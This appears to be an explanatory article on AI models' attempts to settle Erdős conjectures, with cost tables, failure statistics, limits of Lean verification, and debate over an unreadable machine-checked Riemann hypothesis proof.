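|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

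The original run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture settled. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures settled. Most of the money went on conjectures that the model never settled, including 56 on which it made 172 failed attempts in total.

These results don't show how close the model is to settling any particular conjecture. Five failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time even if each attempt had a 45% chance of success, and some of these conjectures got only two attempts. But if all 56 conjectures had the same chance of success per attempt, 172 failures in a row would be unlikely unless that chance was below about 2%.

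A failure may also be due to Lean. A model can find a correct argument that depends on published results missing from Mathlib, and then run out of money while trying to prove those results again. The scores may therefore considerably understate how good the models are at mathematics.

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that, for any fraction, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. No finite list of sets could have settled the conjecture, because a small enough fraction would be compatible with all of them. Lean has confirmed that the sets exist, but the proof doesn't tell us how large they have to be, and nobody has seen one for a very small fraction.

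### Checked but not yet understood

Lean's check of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. Torres reports that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading 250,000 pages at 20 a day would take about 34 years.

Tao has ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they are. A human-readable proof about the equations of fluid flow ranked as the most digested, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, ranked as the least. Rubinstein has since used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof. The guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that are stated in classical terms but not fully proved.

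Tao also wants to know more about how AI systems reach their results. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, he complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not", which makes it impossible to work out a success rate. Feng and colleagues had published Aletheia's failures prominently on his advice. We would need the number of failed attempts and the amount of computing to judge how much effort the search for the Riemann proof took, but neither affects whether the proof is correct.

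Research also involves more than solving problems that someone else has stated. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom also quote, finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the crucial intermediate statements than to prove them. Lean can check a proof of any statement it is given, but it can't identify which statements are worth proving. A program that lists true theorems would produce mostly trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and someone would still have to find the interesting ones.
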